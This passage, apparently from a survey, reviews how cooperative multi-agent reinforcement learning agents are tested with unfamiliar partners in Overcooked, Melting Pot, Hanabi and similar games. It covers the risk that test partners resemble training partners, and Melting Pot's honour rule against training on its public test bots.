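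The second round also complicates the Stag Hunt result. Prosocial agents again did worse overall, and again only they beat the random agent by a significant margin in Clean Up. But this time they also did best in Stag Hunt, Prisoner's Dilemma and two of the Commons Harvest games. The two results need not contradict each other, because version 2.0 has a two-player Stag Hunt alongside the eight-player one and the learning algorithms had changed. The 2021 result also came from a single training run per algorithm in each game. Agents that meet only cooperators have no reason to learn a defence, but how often prosocial training leaves agents without one is less certain than the first experiment suggested.

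The agents' scores with the bots were very close to random in three groups of games: Collaborative Cooking, Running with Scissors and Capture the Flag. Unfamiliar partners may have little to do with the failure in Collaborative Cooking, because in 2021 no agent had beaten the random score there even in training. In Capture the Flag and the eight-player Running with Scissors, the 2021 exploiters, which had trained against the bots, scored far higher than the agents under test, so an agent that practised against those bots could beat them.

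### Seven methods in nine kitchens

Wang and colleagues tested seven training methods in nine Overcooked kitchens, with 20 or 30 partners per kitchen and five seeds per method. One method was plain self-play. Another, E3T, pairs the ego agent with a partner that mixes the agent's own policy with random moves. The other five train the ego agent with a population:

- FCP uses self-play agents from different seeds, plus copies saved earlier in their training.
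- MEP and TrajeDi add incentives for the population to behave in varied ways.
- HSP gives some partners private rewards for events in the game.
- COLE adds to its population generation by generation, concentrating on partners that the existing agents cooperate with badly.

Three population sizes in each kitchen give 27 rankings of the seven methods. Self-play came last in 22 of them. HSP, whose training partners are made much like the test partners, came first in 13, and MEP in eight. Self-play also trained for only 10 million steps, while the ego agents of FCP, MEP and TrajeDi trained for 50 to 100 million. More self-play might only have entrenched the agents' private conventions, but the comparison can't separate the effect of varied partners from that of longer training.

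Two of the older kitchens, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, barely distinguished the methods, and even self-play did well in them. Each cook in Asymmetric Advantages can make soup alone, so a misunderstanding does limited damage. In Forced Coordination, the barrier leaves each cook few jobs to choose from. Gessler and colleagues go further and conclude that the original Overcooked poses no meaningful challenge for zero-shot coordination, which raises doubts about methods tested only there.

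Wang and colleagues instead added harder kitchens. They noticed that the methods differed more where both cooks could use all the equipment, so they added layouts in which the cooks have to interact more often. In Bothway Coordination, both cooks can reach onions and pots, but the dishes and serving point are on one side only. In Blocked Corridor, a passage wide enough for one cook connects the two halves of the kitchen. They also introduced several recipes in three of the older kitchens, including Forced Coordination. The methods' scores spread out in both the new layouts and the kitchens with several recipes, so the weakness lay in particular layouts rather than in the cooking game as a whole. An average over all nine kitchens still includes two in which good and bad methods score almost the same.

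### When more training partners help

Wang and colleagues trained the population methods with 12, 24 and 36 partners, and COLE with 25, 50 and 75. A larger population made a clear difference only in the kitchens with several recipes. They suggest that the simpler kitchens need too few strategies for extra partners to help. FCP and COLE did not improve between the middle and largest sizes. Wang and colleagues attribute this to neither method having a mechanism that promotes variety.

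Agents trained with larger populations also trained for longer. For FCP, MEP and TrajeDi, the ego agent trained for 50 million steps with 12 partners, 80 million with 24 and 100 million with 36. Longer training is most likely to help on the hardest tasks, so some of the improvement in the multi-recipe kitchens may have come from the extra training rather than the variety of partners.

An agent can also fail to benefit from varied training partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a 16-round signalling game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and Bob guesses the number. He gains a point if he is right, loses one if he is wrong, and can pass for zero. He learns the true number after each round, so he can work out Alice's code as they play. If he always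 assumes the same code, and Alice's is equally likely to be any of the 24 possible codes, he is right a quarter of the time and loses half a point per round on average. A Bob who can't adapt therefore does better by passing every time. Training can easily settle on that policy, and a larger population of Alices makes adapting harder to learn.

Ni and colleagues compared such a single agent with an ensemble. They sorted the training partners into groups that cooperated well with one another, trained a specialist for each group, and added a module that picks a specialist based on a new partner's behaviour. In the signalling game, the single agent fell behind the ensemble as the training population grew. In Counter Circuit, with between 5 and 75 training partners and 25 held-out ones, both improved with more training partners, but the ensemble improved more. So a larger population did help in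 an ordinary one-recipe kitchen, over a wider range of sizes than Wang and colleagues tried, and it helped most when the agent could readily adapt to its partner.

### Expert partners

The agents in ZSC-Eval had lower BR-Prox with the stronger half of the test partners, and enlarging the training population helped less with those partners. Wang and colleagues suspect that current methods don't produce enough varied experts to train with. FCP, for example, builds its population from copies saved at the start, middle and end of each partner's training. If it takes one of each, only a third of the population is fully trained, and enlarging the population adds as many beginners as experts.

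Another possible reason is that clashing habits do more harm with a strong cook, who adds a lot only if its partner leaves it the right jobs and stays out of its way. A weak cook contributes little, so the best response is to do most of the cooking alone, which any competent cook can learn. If so, an agent would do relatively badly with strong partners even after training with plenty of experts, unless it could also recognise which kind of expert it had met. Changing the share of experts in the training population while keeping its size and the amount of practice fixed would help distinguish the two explanations.

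### Three attackers and a goalkeeper

In the football scenario, Wang and colleagues used three seeds per method and played ten episodes with each combination of test partners.

| Method | BR-Prox | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.20 | 0.14–0.24 |
| E3T | 0.66 | 0.59–0.74 |
| COLE | 0.75 | 0.69–0.84 |
| FCP | 0.78 | 0.72–0.85 |
| MEP | 0.78 | 0.71–0.85 |
| HSP | 0.80 | 0.72–0.88 |
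| TrajeDi | 0.81 | 0.75–0.89 |

Self-play is worst by a wide margin. Among the other six methods, the intervals overlap for every pair except E3T and TrajeDi, whose intervals are 0.01 apart. TrajeDi ranks first in football but came first in only two of the 27 Overcooked rankings, although Wang and colleagues describe the football ranking as similar to the one in Overcooked. The football results support training agents with partners other than exact copies of themselves, but they can't show which population method is best. E3T may also have been at a disadvantage because Wang and colleagues left out its partner-modeling component.

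### Training with partners that want something else

The 2021 Stag Hunt agents failed because their training companions all had the same preferences. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this in *Bidirectional Distillation* by replacing some agents during training with stand-ins whose preferences shift. Some earlier methods train with old copies of the agents, but these only repeat what the group has done before.

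The stand-ins learn in two alternating phases. To measure how far a stand-in's policy $\phi$ is from an agent's policy $\pi$ after an observation $o$, Feng and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \phi) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid o) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid o)}{\phi(a \mid o)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. In the forward phase, the stand-ins reduce it and so imitate the agents. They update only occasionally, so they behave like slightly older copies. In the reverse phase, they increase it. Suppose an agent cooperates 80% of the time. A stand-in that chooses at random has a divergence of about 0.19 from it, while one that defects 80% of the time has a divergence of 0.83. Maximizing the divergence therefore pushes a stand-in past randomness towards the opposite preference. A stand-in pushed too far could become useless as a partner, so Feng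 and colleagues make the learning rate in this phase a hundred times smaller.

The method had the highest score of six methods in 22 of 25 scenarios, tested with three seeds across five Melting Pot substrates with five scenarios each. In Pure Coordination in the Matrix, where players have to settle on the same colour, removing the reverse phase lowered the score to about that of RPM, a method that trains with a ranked store of old policies. This result comes from only one game, but it is better evidence than the ranking because it isolates the effect of partners that depart from what the group already does.

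The size of the improvement is hard to judge because Feng and colleagues scaled the scores so that the worst of the six methods got 0 and the best got 1 in each scenario. They included no exploiter or random agent for comparison. RandNet, which was designed to cope with unfamiliar visuals rather than unfamiliar partners, scored lowest in 23 of the 25 scenarios. The new method's 1.00 in several Coins scenarios therefore means only that no other method did better. MAPPO, an ordinary multi-agent algorithm with no special preparation for unfamiliar partners, scored between 0.73 and 0.97 in Coins. None of the agents that Agapiou and colleagues trained had learned to cooperate in that game, and these scores can't show whether agents trained with any of the six methods did.

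### Partners who walk out of sight

The newest results that draw on both benchmarks are in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). Their agent sees only the squares around it, so it often loses sight of its partner. It trains with artificial partners from a generative model and learns to estimate where its real partner is and what that partner will do next. For a burrito-making game similar to Overcooked, they used ZSC-Eval's approach to choose 12 test partners from 24 candidates in each of four kitchens.

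The PIP method earned 249 points in the open kitchen, against 166 for the best of six other methods, and 126 against 77 in the ring-shaped kitchen. But in the forced-coordination kitchen, all seven methods scored between 18 and 25, with standard errors of 4 to 9 points, so scores in this type of layout again did not separate them. In a two-player version of Melting Pot's Coop Mining, with three official bots, PIP earned 214 and the two rival methods earned 171 and 153.

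Yang and colleagues also measured what each part of PIP adds in the open kitchen. An agent trained with an earlier method that has neither part earned 163. A better generator of training partners alone raised this to 182, and estimating the partner's position and behaviour alone raised it to 183. With both, the agent earned 249. More varied training partners helped much more when the agent could also keep track of its current partner, which agrees with what Ni and colleagues found for larger populations.

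These scores are average rewards, so they give more weight to partners with whom a high score is possible. *CooT* (2025), which also selects its test partners by BR-Div, reports the best-response return for each partner, so readers can correct for this weighting.

### What a drop in score can be blamed on

It is tempting to read the drop from an agent's training score to its test score as a measure of how much it has overfitted to its companions. *PopGen* (2026) reports both scores for four methods, averaged over five runs. They include CoMeDi, which trains partners to follow different conventions. The results in Overcooked and a foraging game show why the drop alone is a poor guide:

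| Method | Overcooked, training partners | Overcooked, held-out partners | Foraging, training partners | Foraging, held-out partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 134 | 63 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| FCP | 157 | 41 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MEP | 126 | 34 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| CoMeDi | 313 | 86 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

In Overcooked, CoMeDi's score drops the most between training partners and held-out partners, by 227 points, but it still has the highest average with the held-out partners. Its training score is high partly because of its training partners, which differ for each method. In the foraging game, CoMeDi has the lowest score with both sets of partners, so unfamiliar partners can't be the main problem. Scores also varied a great deal between runs. The standard deviation of self-play's Overcooked scores was larger than the mean for both sets of partners, so small differences in that game mean little.

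A population that has learned nothing shows no drop in score when it plays with withheld partners. The 2021 agents in Collaborative Cooking would look perfectly robust by this measure, because they did as badly with their own companions as with anyone else. The training score therefore has to be checked first. If it is near random, the agents have not learned the game, and more varied partners may even make it harder to learn.

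Agents that score well in training but poorly in the test may have come to rely on their companions' habits, or may never have explored the behaviour the test requires. Agapiou and colleagues tested copies of their agents saved throughout training, which can help distinguish these causes. If early copies cope with defectors and later ones don't, the agents lost the skill during training. If no copy copes, the group probably never explored the right response. The remedy would then be to make the missing situations occur in training, as Gessler and colleagues did with varied starting positions and Feng and colleagues with contrary stand-ins.

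The test partners may cause some of the drop, however well the agents play. In Clean Up, even a perfect population scores lower among free riders than among its own members. Suppose a population scores 100 per agent in training and 40 among free riders. If the best possible score among those free riders is 45, the agents played almost perfectly, but if it is 90, they missed more than half of the reward available to them.

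## When test and training partners come from the same recipe

Suppose a developer trains an agent with 36 partners produced by some method, then runs the method again with different random seeds and tests the agent with the resulting partners. The agent has never met these partners, but they are of the same kind as those it trained with. A good score shows that the agent copes with more partners of that kind, but it is little evidence of how the agent would do with any other kind.

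The ten-lever game is an extreme case. A tester could train a thousand self-play partners and never get one that pulls the lever with the 0.9 reward, although a careful stranger has good reason to pull it.

### The older test partners

Wang and colleagues compared the kinds of test partner that earlier Overcooked research used. They counted a kind as "unseen" if it didn't resemble the partners agents train with.

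| Test partners | Cost | Ease of extending to new games | Unseen | Varied | Can match partners met in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | High | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Models that imitate people | Medium | Weak | Yes | No | No |
| Self-play agents | Low | Strong | No | No | No |
| Agents trained by rival methods | Low | Moderate | No | No | No |
| Hand-written specialists | High | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
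| Random agents | Low | Strong | Yes | No | No |
| ZSC-Eval's partners | Low | Strong | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every kind of test partner except people gives repeatable results. Imitators need recordings of human games, and an expert has to write each specialist by hand. Random agents take almost no effort to make, but none of them plays well.

If agents trained by rival methods are tested with one another, some will meet partners from their own training population, or even copies of themselves, and score too well. Removing those partners leaves each method with a different set, so the scores are no longer comparable.

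A less obvious flaw of self-play agents is their lack of variety. Wang and colleagues compressed the event counts of several MEP populations in Counter Circuit and Asymmetric Advantages into a few dimensions and plotted them. The populations behaved much alike despite having different random seeds, training settings and network designs. MEP training includes a bonus for varied actions, so plain self-play would probably not have produced more variety. A tester who trains a fresh pool by self-play gets roughly the population that agents trained with methods such as FCP have already practised with.

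This seems to conflict with how poorly self-play agents do in cross-play. In experiments by Gessler and colleagues, such agents earned less than half as much in Coordination Ring with partners from other seeds as with partners from their own seed. But two cooks can fetch and deliver the same amounts and still keep colliding, because event counts ignore direction and timing. A partner from another seed is unfamiliar to an agent that has trained only with itself, while an agent that has trained with a dozen seeds has already played with many such partners.

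Whether a partner counts as unseen therefore depends on the agent under test, and a table with one entry per kind of partner can't show this. Random agents are partly familiar to E3T, because its training partners sometimes move at random. Carroll and colleagues trained agents with one model of human play and tested them with another, so imitators were familiar to those agents.

Methods can rank differently when test partners are made the same way as training partners. In Counter Circuit, COLE ranked first of five methods with self-play test partners, but fourth with both ZSC-Eval's partners and people. Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) ranked fourth with the self-play partners and first with the other two groups. In Coordination Ring, people also scored higher with HSP than with COLE, while COLE again scored higher than HSP with the self-play partners.

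### A method that trains with the test's own recipe

HSP, which Yu and colleagues introduced, is an awkward case for ZSC-Eval because Wang and colleagues describe its population as constructed "analogously" to their test pool. HSP keeps half of its event-rewarded partners and trains the ego agent with a mixture of these and MEP partners. Wang and colleagues also built most of ZSC-Eval on HSP's published code and kept most of its training settings, which could help HSP even if the test partners were completely unlike its training partners.

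HSP came first in 48% of the 27 Overcooked rankings and MEP in 30%, but their overall records are closer. HSP finished in the top two 19 times and MEP 18 times, and their average ranks were 2.0 and 2.4. The rankings are not independent, because each kitchen supplies three of them.

Wang and colleagues name two differences between HSP's population and their own. They select partners by BR-Div, where HSP uses a greedy search for varied behaviour, and they restrict the rewards to rule out unreasonable partners. Even with these changes, the test partners are still the same kind as HSP's, trained with rewards for events. BR-Div only determines which of these partners enter the test. Restricting the rewards removes the most extreme ones, and those that remain may fall well within the range that HSP trained on.

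Results with people give some idea of how much the shared recipe matters. In Counter Circuit, HSP ranked first both in ZSC-Eval and with people, so its lead there can't be only an effect of the shared recipe. It ranked third with the human imitators. In Coordination Ring, HSP ranked second in ZSC-Eval but third with people. It also ranked second with the imitators, which don't share its recipe, so the recipe is a less convincing explanation for the higher rank.

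A second comparison is less favourable. *CooT* tests HSP and MEP alongside its own agent, which adapts to a partner by using their last five games together as context. With event-rewarded, fully trained test partners, HSP averaged 56 points across five kitchens and MEP averaged 42. In Coordination Ring, HSP scored 41 with these partners and MEP scored 40, but when 36 people played with both agents in that kitchen, they averaged 40.5 points with HSP and 53 with MEP. The reported error on each human score is about 5 points, so the gap could be partly chance. Still, a lower score for HSP with people is what one would expect if event-rewarded test partners inflate HSP's scores.

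The football results offer little support for a large advantage, since HSP finished just behind TrajeDi and barely ahead of MEP and FCP. But the confidence intervals were so wide that HSP could have gained several hundredths of BR-Prox from the shared recipe undetected.

Withholding events as well as agents would give a clearer answer. HSP could train with partners that have preferences about onions and pots, then be tested with partners that have preferences about dishes and deliveries. If it kept its lead over MEP, it would have learned to handle preferences in general. If the lead disappeared, much of its score in the present test would come from practice with the same preferences.

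HSP's advantage is also arguably fair. If people do resemble cooks with preferences for certain events, a developer who trains with such cooks has made a good choice and deserves the higher score. The overlap between training and test partners is misleading only to the extent that the partners an agent meets in use differ from these cooks.

### Different individuals or different kinds?

CooT's training partners include 21 event-rewarded agents and 15 MEP agents. Its training and test partners come from the same initial pool, so its developers ran two checks for overlap, both in Coordination Ring.

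In the first, they swapped partners and best responses between the training and test populations, and only the original pairs earned high returns. An agent that had only memorised the best response to one training partner would therefore do badly in the test. This is also good evidence that the two populations don't share agents, since a partner that appeared in both would have played well with its best response from either population.

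However, self-play agents from different seeds would also pass this check, because each plays well with its own companion and badly with the others. Wang and colleagues still class such agents as familiar. Comparing swaps between the two populations with swaps inside the training population would be more informative. If both kinds fail equally often, test partners differ from training partners as much as training partners differ from one another.

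The second check compared what the partners do in 10,000 randomly chosen positions. It used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two policies $P$ and $Q$ are from their average $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q\,\|\,M)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It averaged 0.331 between training and test partners, and 0.298 between a random policy and the test partners. The developers conclude from this that the training partners resemble the test partners less than random play does.

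This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random policy gives every action some probability. Overcooked has six actions, so each gets one sixth. If a test partner puts all its probability on one action in each position, the random policy's divergence from it is always 0.454, using natural logarithms. A second partner that also puts all its probability on one action has a divergence from the first of 0 where they agree and 0.693 where they don't. If they agree in 30% of positions, the average is 0.485, so the second partner is further from the first than the random policy is. Two cooks with identical preferences could easily disagree in 70% of positions, for instance because one walks clockwise and the other anticlockwise.

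The checks show that CooT's test partners are new individuals whose conventions differ from those of its training partners, but they can't show that the test partners are of a new kind. The CooT paper also gives no figure for the divergence among the training partners for comparison.

CooT's developers also repeated the test with two more sets of partners, chosen at random rather than by BR-Div. HSP scored 41, 46 and 36 with the three sets, and CooT scored 38, 46 and 47. HSP went from first of four methods to third, although the error on CooT's last score was 13 points. All three sets share a recipe, so the change came only from which partners were selected.

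Yang and colleagues used different recipes for training and test partners in their October 2026 study of agents that often lose sight of their partners. Their method, PIP, learns to generate training partners from recorded games between MEP agents. In the burrito-making game, they recorded three games for each of the 576 ordered pairs of 24 MEP agents, including each agent paired with itself. They then tested with 12 event-rewarded partners, and used no such partners, saved copies or reward weights to train the agents under test. The comparison did not include HSP. PIP's large lead in the open kitchen therefore can't come from practice with the test's recipe.

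Even so, the partners in both groups learned the same game by reinforcement learning, and the game's own reward still counted in their training. The groups differ in what else the training rewarded, so the test covers changes in partners' preferences better than changes in how partners learn.

### Changing the code, then the algorithm

Wolski and colleagues measured how much implementation details matter when the learning rule stays the same. In their August 2026 comparison of Other-Play agents, they varied details such as the network's memory component, number of layers and starting weights, and how the learning rate declined. They trained eight seeds of each of 22 versions, then discarded the 11 versions that played poorly even with their own partners. For the remaining versions, average scores were almost the same within versions (95% interval 4.61–5.17) and across them (4.75–4.94).

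Retraining test partners with different code may therefore produce agents no more unfamiliar than a new seed would, much as the MEP populations behaved alike despite their different networks. The experiment covered only one learning rule and one game, Yokai, so other methods may be more sensitive to a change of code.

Changing the algorithm has a much larger effect. Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, distinguish two tests that researchers had both called cross-play. If an algorithm $\alpha$ produces a policy $\pi$, its *intra-algorithm* score pairs $\pi$ with policies from other runs of $\alpha$, and its *inter-algorithm* score pairs it with policies from different algorithms $\beta$:

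$$J_{\text{intra}}(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\pi' \sim \alpha}\left[J(\pi,\pi')\right] \qquad J_{\text{inter}}(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \alpha,\; \pi' \sim \beta,\; \beta \neq \alpha}\left[J(\pi,\pi')\right]$$

Lucas and Allen paired 128 Hanabi agents from nine algorithms and ran 2,500 games per pairing, almost 41 million in all. Five of the nine algorithms show the range of results. SAD and IQL are self-play methods, and the versions of SAD with Other-Play and Any-Play also learn to predict hidden information.

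| Algorithm | Self-play | Other runs of the same algorithm | Other algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| IQL | 23.8 | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 |
| SAD with Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 |

Off-Belief Learning has an agent interpret its partner's past moves as if they were random, which prevents the pair from developing a private code. Independent runs converge on the same way of playing, so their agents work well together. Agents from other algorithms play differently, and the score falls from 24.2 to 5.2 when they are the partners. A test that used only partners from new runs of Off-Belief Learning would not have revealed this drop.

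However, partners from the same algorithm are sometimes harder to work with. SAD agents did better with other algorithms' agents than with agents from other SAD runs, because each run developed its own conventions. Sharing a recipe helps an agent only if the recipe leads to similar conventions in each run, or if training included enough partners to cover the different ones.

Across the nine algorithms, Lucas and Allen found a correlation of only 0.24 between the intra-algorithm and inter-algorithm scores. Off-Belief Learning accounts for almost all of the mismatch, and the correlation among the other eight is about 0.95. Testing agents only with partners trained by the same algorithm would therefore have ranked most of these methods sensibly, but it would have ranked Off-Belief Learning first even though it scored worst with partners from other algorithms.

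Lucas and Allen's own method, Any-Play, is meant to prepare an agent for many playing styles. At the start of each training game, one player receives a random number $z$, which its partner can't see. Both players earn the game's reward plus a bonus of $\lambda \log q(z \mid o)$, where $q(z \mid o)$ is the probability the partner assigns to $z$ after observing $o$, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. The first player therefore learns a recognisable style for each number, while the partner, the only one of the two used in the tests, learns to recognise the styles and play well with them.

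Like any inter-algorithm score, Any-Play's first place depends partly on which agents were in the pool. Of the 104 agents Lucas and Allen took from earlier work, 74 used SAD, which Any-Play also builds on. The two versions of Any-Play also count as different algorithms, so each was scored with agents trained with the same bonus. To reduce such bias, Lucas and Allen ran another test using only partners from SAD, IQL and one other algorithm not designed for play with strangers. The better version of Any-Play still came first, with 7.4 points against 5.9 for the same method without the bonus. Off-Belief Learning scored 1.0. The maximum score in Hanabi is 25, so none of the methods played well with these partners.

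### Changing how the partners are made

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, October 2026) measures the effect of changing the recipe most directly. It uses a game in which two players land a spacecraft together. The agent under test controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

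They made partners in four ways. Some came from FCP, some from population-based training (PBT), where many agents learn with one another, and some from pairs that learned together. The rest learned under limits based on human physiology. These last partners reacted in about 140 to 190 milliseconds on average, had to pause after acting, and missed small changes in speed and tilt. Simmons and colleagues chose such limits over rewards meant to force variety because they think those rewards reflect the designer's biases.

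They trained ten agents with each kind of partner and tested them with 15 new partners of every kind, for a total of 96,000 games. The middle columns give average returns.

| Agents trained with | New partners of the same kind | Partners of the other three kinds | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBT partners | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 | −58.3 to −15.8 |
| FCP partners | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 | −70.7 to −28.9 |
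| A partner learning alongside | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 | −51.1 to +5.5 |
| Partners with human-like limits | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 | +23.1 to +125.3 |

Simmons and colleagues conclude that PBT and FCP agents depend on the procedure that produced their partners, while agents trained with the limited partners do not. They also note that the limited partners were the hardest for every agent, which complicates the comparison. These partners count as "other" for the first three groups of agents and as familiar for the fourth, which lowers the first three changes and raises the last.

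The published averages let us remove this effect by comparing different agents with the same partners. With PBT partners, agents trained on PBT partners earned 277.9, only slightly more than the 273 or so earned by agents trained only with the limited partners. With FCP partners, the corresponding figures were 280.1 and about 277. With partners from the jointly trained pairs, agents that had not trained with that kind of partner did slightly better than those that had, at about 250 against 242.7. The drop for PBT and FCP agents therefore came mostly from meeting harder partners, and much less from meeting unfamiliar ones.

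Familiarity seems to have mattered more with the limited partners. Agents that had trained with this kind of partner scored 10.5 points higher than the PBT agents and 20.8 higher than the FCP agents. With partners that neither side had trained with, they scored 4.5 points lower than the PBT agents and 4.0 higher than the FCP agents. Training with the matching kind of partner thus added roughly 15 points, on returns of about 200, although the intervals around these differences are wide.

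This difference makes sense because the limited partners vary much more than the others. For every agent, the standard deviation of returns across the 15 limited partners was over 100 points, compared with 7 to 29 for the other kinds. PBT and FCP partners may be similar enough to any competent player that an agent needs no special practice with them, while slow partners with patchy perception require skills that ordinary training doesn't teach. By the same reasoning, HSP should benefit most from its shared recipe in kitchens where event-rewarded cooks behave least like ordinary ones.

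### A pool with several recipes

*JaxAHT*, a software library for training and testing cooperative agents, mixes several recipes in one test pool. Its Overcooked partners include hand-coded agents with fixed roles and agents that imitate the people Carroll and colleagues recorded. The rest come from four training methods: ordinary self-play with PPO, BRDiv, its extension LBRDiv, and CoMeDi.

Several of the methods under test are therefore evaluated with partners made the same way as their training partners. BRDiv, LBRDiv and CoMeDi each generate both training and test partners. FCP trains with self-play agents, so the self-play test partners also resemble its training partners. The test pool contains no partners generated by ROTATE, TrajeDi or COLE.

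In their checks, the developers paired every test partner with every other partner's best response. Most of these mismatched pairs did worse than the original ones, but some groups of them kept high returns, especially within a type such as the self-play agents. An agent that learns to play with one of the partners in such a group has partly learned to play with the others.

They also trained a network to identify each pair from a recording of its play, and found that the pairs fell into largely separate clusters. This makes duplicates in the pool unlikely but does not rule out shared recipes, because a network trained to tell pairs apart will use any consistent difference in their habits, even between pairs made from the same recipe.

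No method came first in every task. ROTATE, FCP and CoMeDi were the strongest overall, and each came first in at least one. Two of the three were tested with partners made by the same recipe as their training partners, but so were BRDiv and LBRDiv, which were not among the strongest. A shared recipe was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a high rank.

The main advantage of a mixed pool is that testers can break down scores by partner type. COLE was often the weakest method overall, but it did best with the self-play partners. The developers infer that its training population resembles self-play agents, which fits with COLE ranking first with self-play test partners in Counter Circuit. If the pool had contained only such partners, COLE would again have looked much better than it was.

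JaxAHT also guards against another kind of leakage. It tried up to 140 combinations of settings for each method and task, and chose the best by how well the agents played with a separate set of validation partners. Choosing by test scores would have tuned the agents to the test partners, even though they never trained with them. Using separate partners doesn't fully solve this problem either, because choosing with validation partners made in the same way as the test partners would still favour settings that suit that recipe.

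A mixed pool also helps avoid the unfairness that Wang and colleagues found in cross-play between methods. Testers can compare two methods using only partners from recipes that neither trained with, as Simmons and colleagues did. To compare FCP and CoMeDi, testers could still use the hand-written cooks, the human imitators and the BRDiv and LBRDiv partners in JaxAHT's Overcooked pool. ZSC-Eval's pool can't be used this way to compare HSP and MEP, because every partner in it comes from event rewards.

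## When the test bots are public: Melting Pot's honour rule and its 2023 contest

A shared recipe gives an agent only indirect knowledge of its test partners, but that knowledge can be exact if the developer has copies of the partners themselves. Anyone can get copies of Melting Pot's test bots, because Google DeepMind's public code repository includes them in the test scenarios and can be installed with a single command. The repository still calls the scenarios "held-out", but only researchers' own restraint keeps them out of training. Agapiou and colleagues say that "anything goes" in training as long as nobody cheats by training on the test set. They want researchers to be free to invent new training methods, and they think a rigorous common test makes further rules unnecessary.

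### Training, tuning and reading

The software does not enforce this rule. Melting Pot's own exploiters train directly on test scenarios, and a developer who wanted a higher score could train agents the same way. The published score would not show this, so other researchers would have to inspect the training code or test the agents with new bots to find out.

A developer can also break the rule without training on a scenario, by using test scores to choose which agent to report. Agapiou and colleagues published test scores for saved copies of their agents, which help explain failures but also show which copy did best. Suppose a developer has 20 saved copies that are equally good with strangers in general, and their scores in a scenario vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so reporting that copy adds roughly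 0.09. Running more test games will remove this advantage if it comes from luck in the games, but if some copies happen to suit these bots, it will remain until someone tests with different ones.

The same problem arises with settings such as the learning rate. Agapiou and colleagues state that they did not tune their agents on generalization scores. They chose settings on a limited set of substrates, based on how well agents did with their own population and how well they did when trained as exploiters. Exploiters train against the test bots, so the bots had some influence on the settings. The effect on the final scores is probably small, because learning quickly against known bots is a different skill from coping with unfamiliar ones.

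The honour rule doesn't cover a developer who only reads about the bots. Agapiou and colleagues describe every scenario in their report, since no one could interpret the scores otherwise. A developer could learn from the description of Clean Up that some bots never clean the river, train some free riders by the published method, and let the focal agents practise with them. The developer wouldn't have used any official bots in training, and Melting Pot's designers encourage developers to invent training partners. But in the test, the focal agents would meet near copies of the bots they trained with. Anyone who has read the report has this knowledge, even if they don't intend to use it.

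### Testing on a game the agents have not played

One way to keep agents from encountering a game's test bots during training is to train them only on other games. According to the appendix of *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained agents on five Melting Pot games and tested them on a sixth. Their method, MRDG, looks up what other players did in similar positions and uses the result to generate part of the agent's network.

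This measures something different from an ordinary Melting Pot score. An agent that has never played the game may fail because of its partners or because it can't play the game. It may also succeed without responding to its partners. In Stag Hunt, Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, three of the six games, players collect green tokens to cooperate and red ones to defect. An agent that learned to collect green in two of these games could carry the habit into the third and do well among cooperators.

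The main text describes a different split, in which agents trained on all six games and were tested on one scenario from each. The Clean Up results fit this description better. MRDG earned 233 there, while three rival methods earned between 18 and 152. Scoring 233 would be hard without training on Clean Up, because none of the other five games has a river to clean or apples to eat. If the agents did train on it, their scores are more comparable to ordinary Melting Pot scores, although one scenario per game covers few kinds of partner. The Overcooked split is clear. Agents trained in four kitchens and were tested in a fifth, Coordination Ring, so both the kitchen and the partner were new to them.

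### A contest with hidden scenarios

In 2023, researchers from the Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind ran a contest whose final scenarios were hidden from entrants. Trivedi and colleagues report that over 600 people took part, in more than 100 teams. Each team had to submit a population of agents for each of four games, which were Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma and Territory: Rooms. In the last of these, nine players start in separate rooms and earn reward by claiming walls with a coloured beam. They can also break through walls and permanently remove one another from the game. Teams could train their agents in any way they liked or write the policies by hand.

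The organisers made 51 new scenarios for the contest and ran it in three phases:

| Phase | Scenarios | What entrants received | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | Bots, code and scores | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice, ten days | 12 of the 51 hidden | Scores only | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 hidden | Nothing until the end | 80 | 23 | 8 |

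The honour rule did not apply to the 22 public scenarios, which entrants could use however they wished. One team added the public bots to its training, found that they slowed training without helping much, and left them out of its final entry. The same team tried switching between scenarios from one episode to the next, but rewards differed so much in size between scenarios that training became unstable.

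Other teams made more use of what they knew about the bots' behaviour. One added a selfish player to its Clean Up training because it expected selfish bots in the test. It also reasoned that bots that retaliate after a set number of defections make defection attractive in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither step would clearly break the honour rule in the ordinary benchmark.

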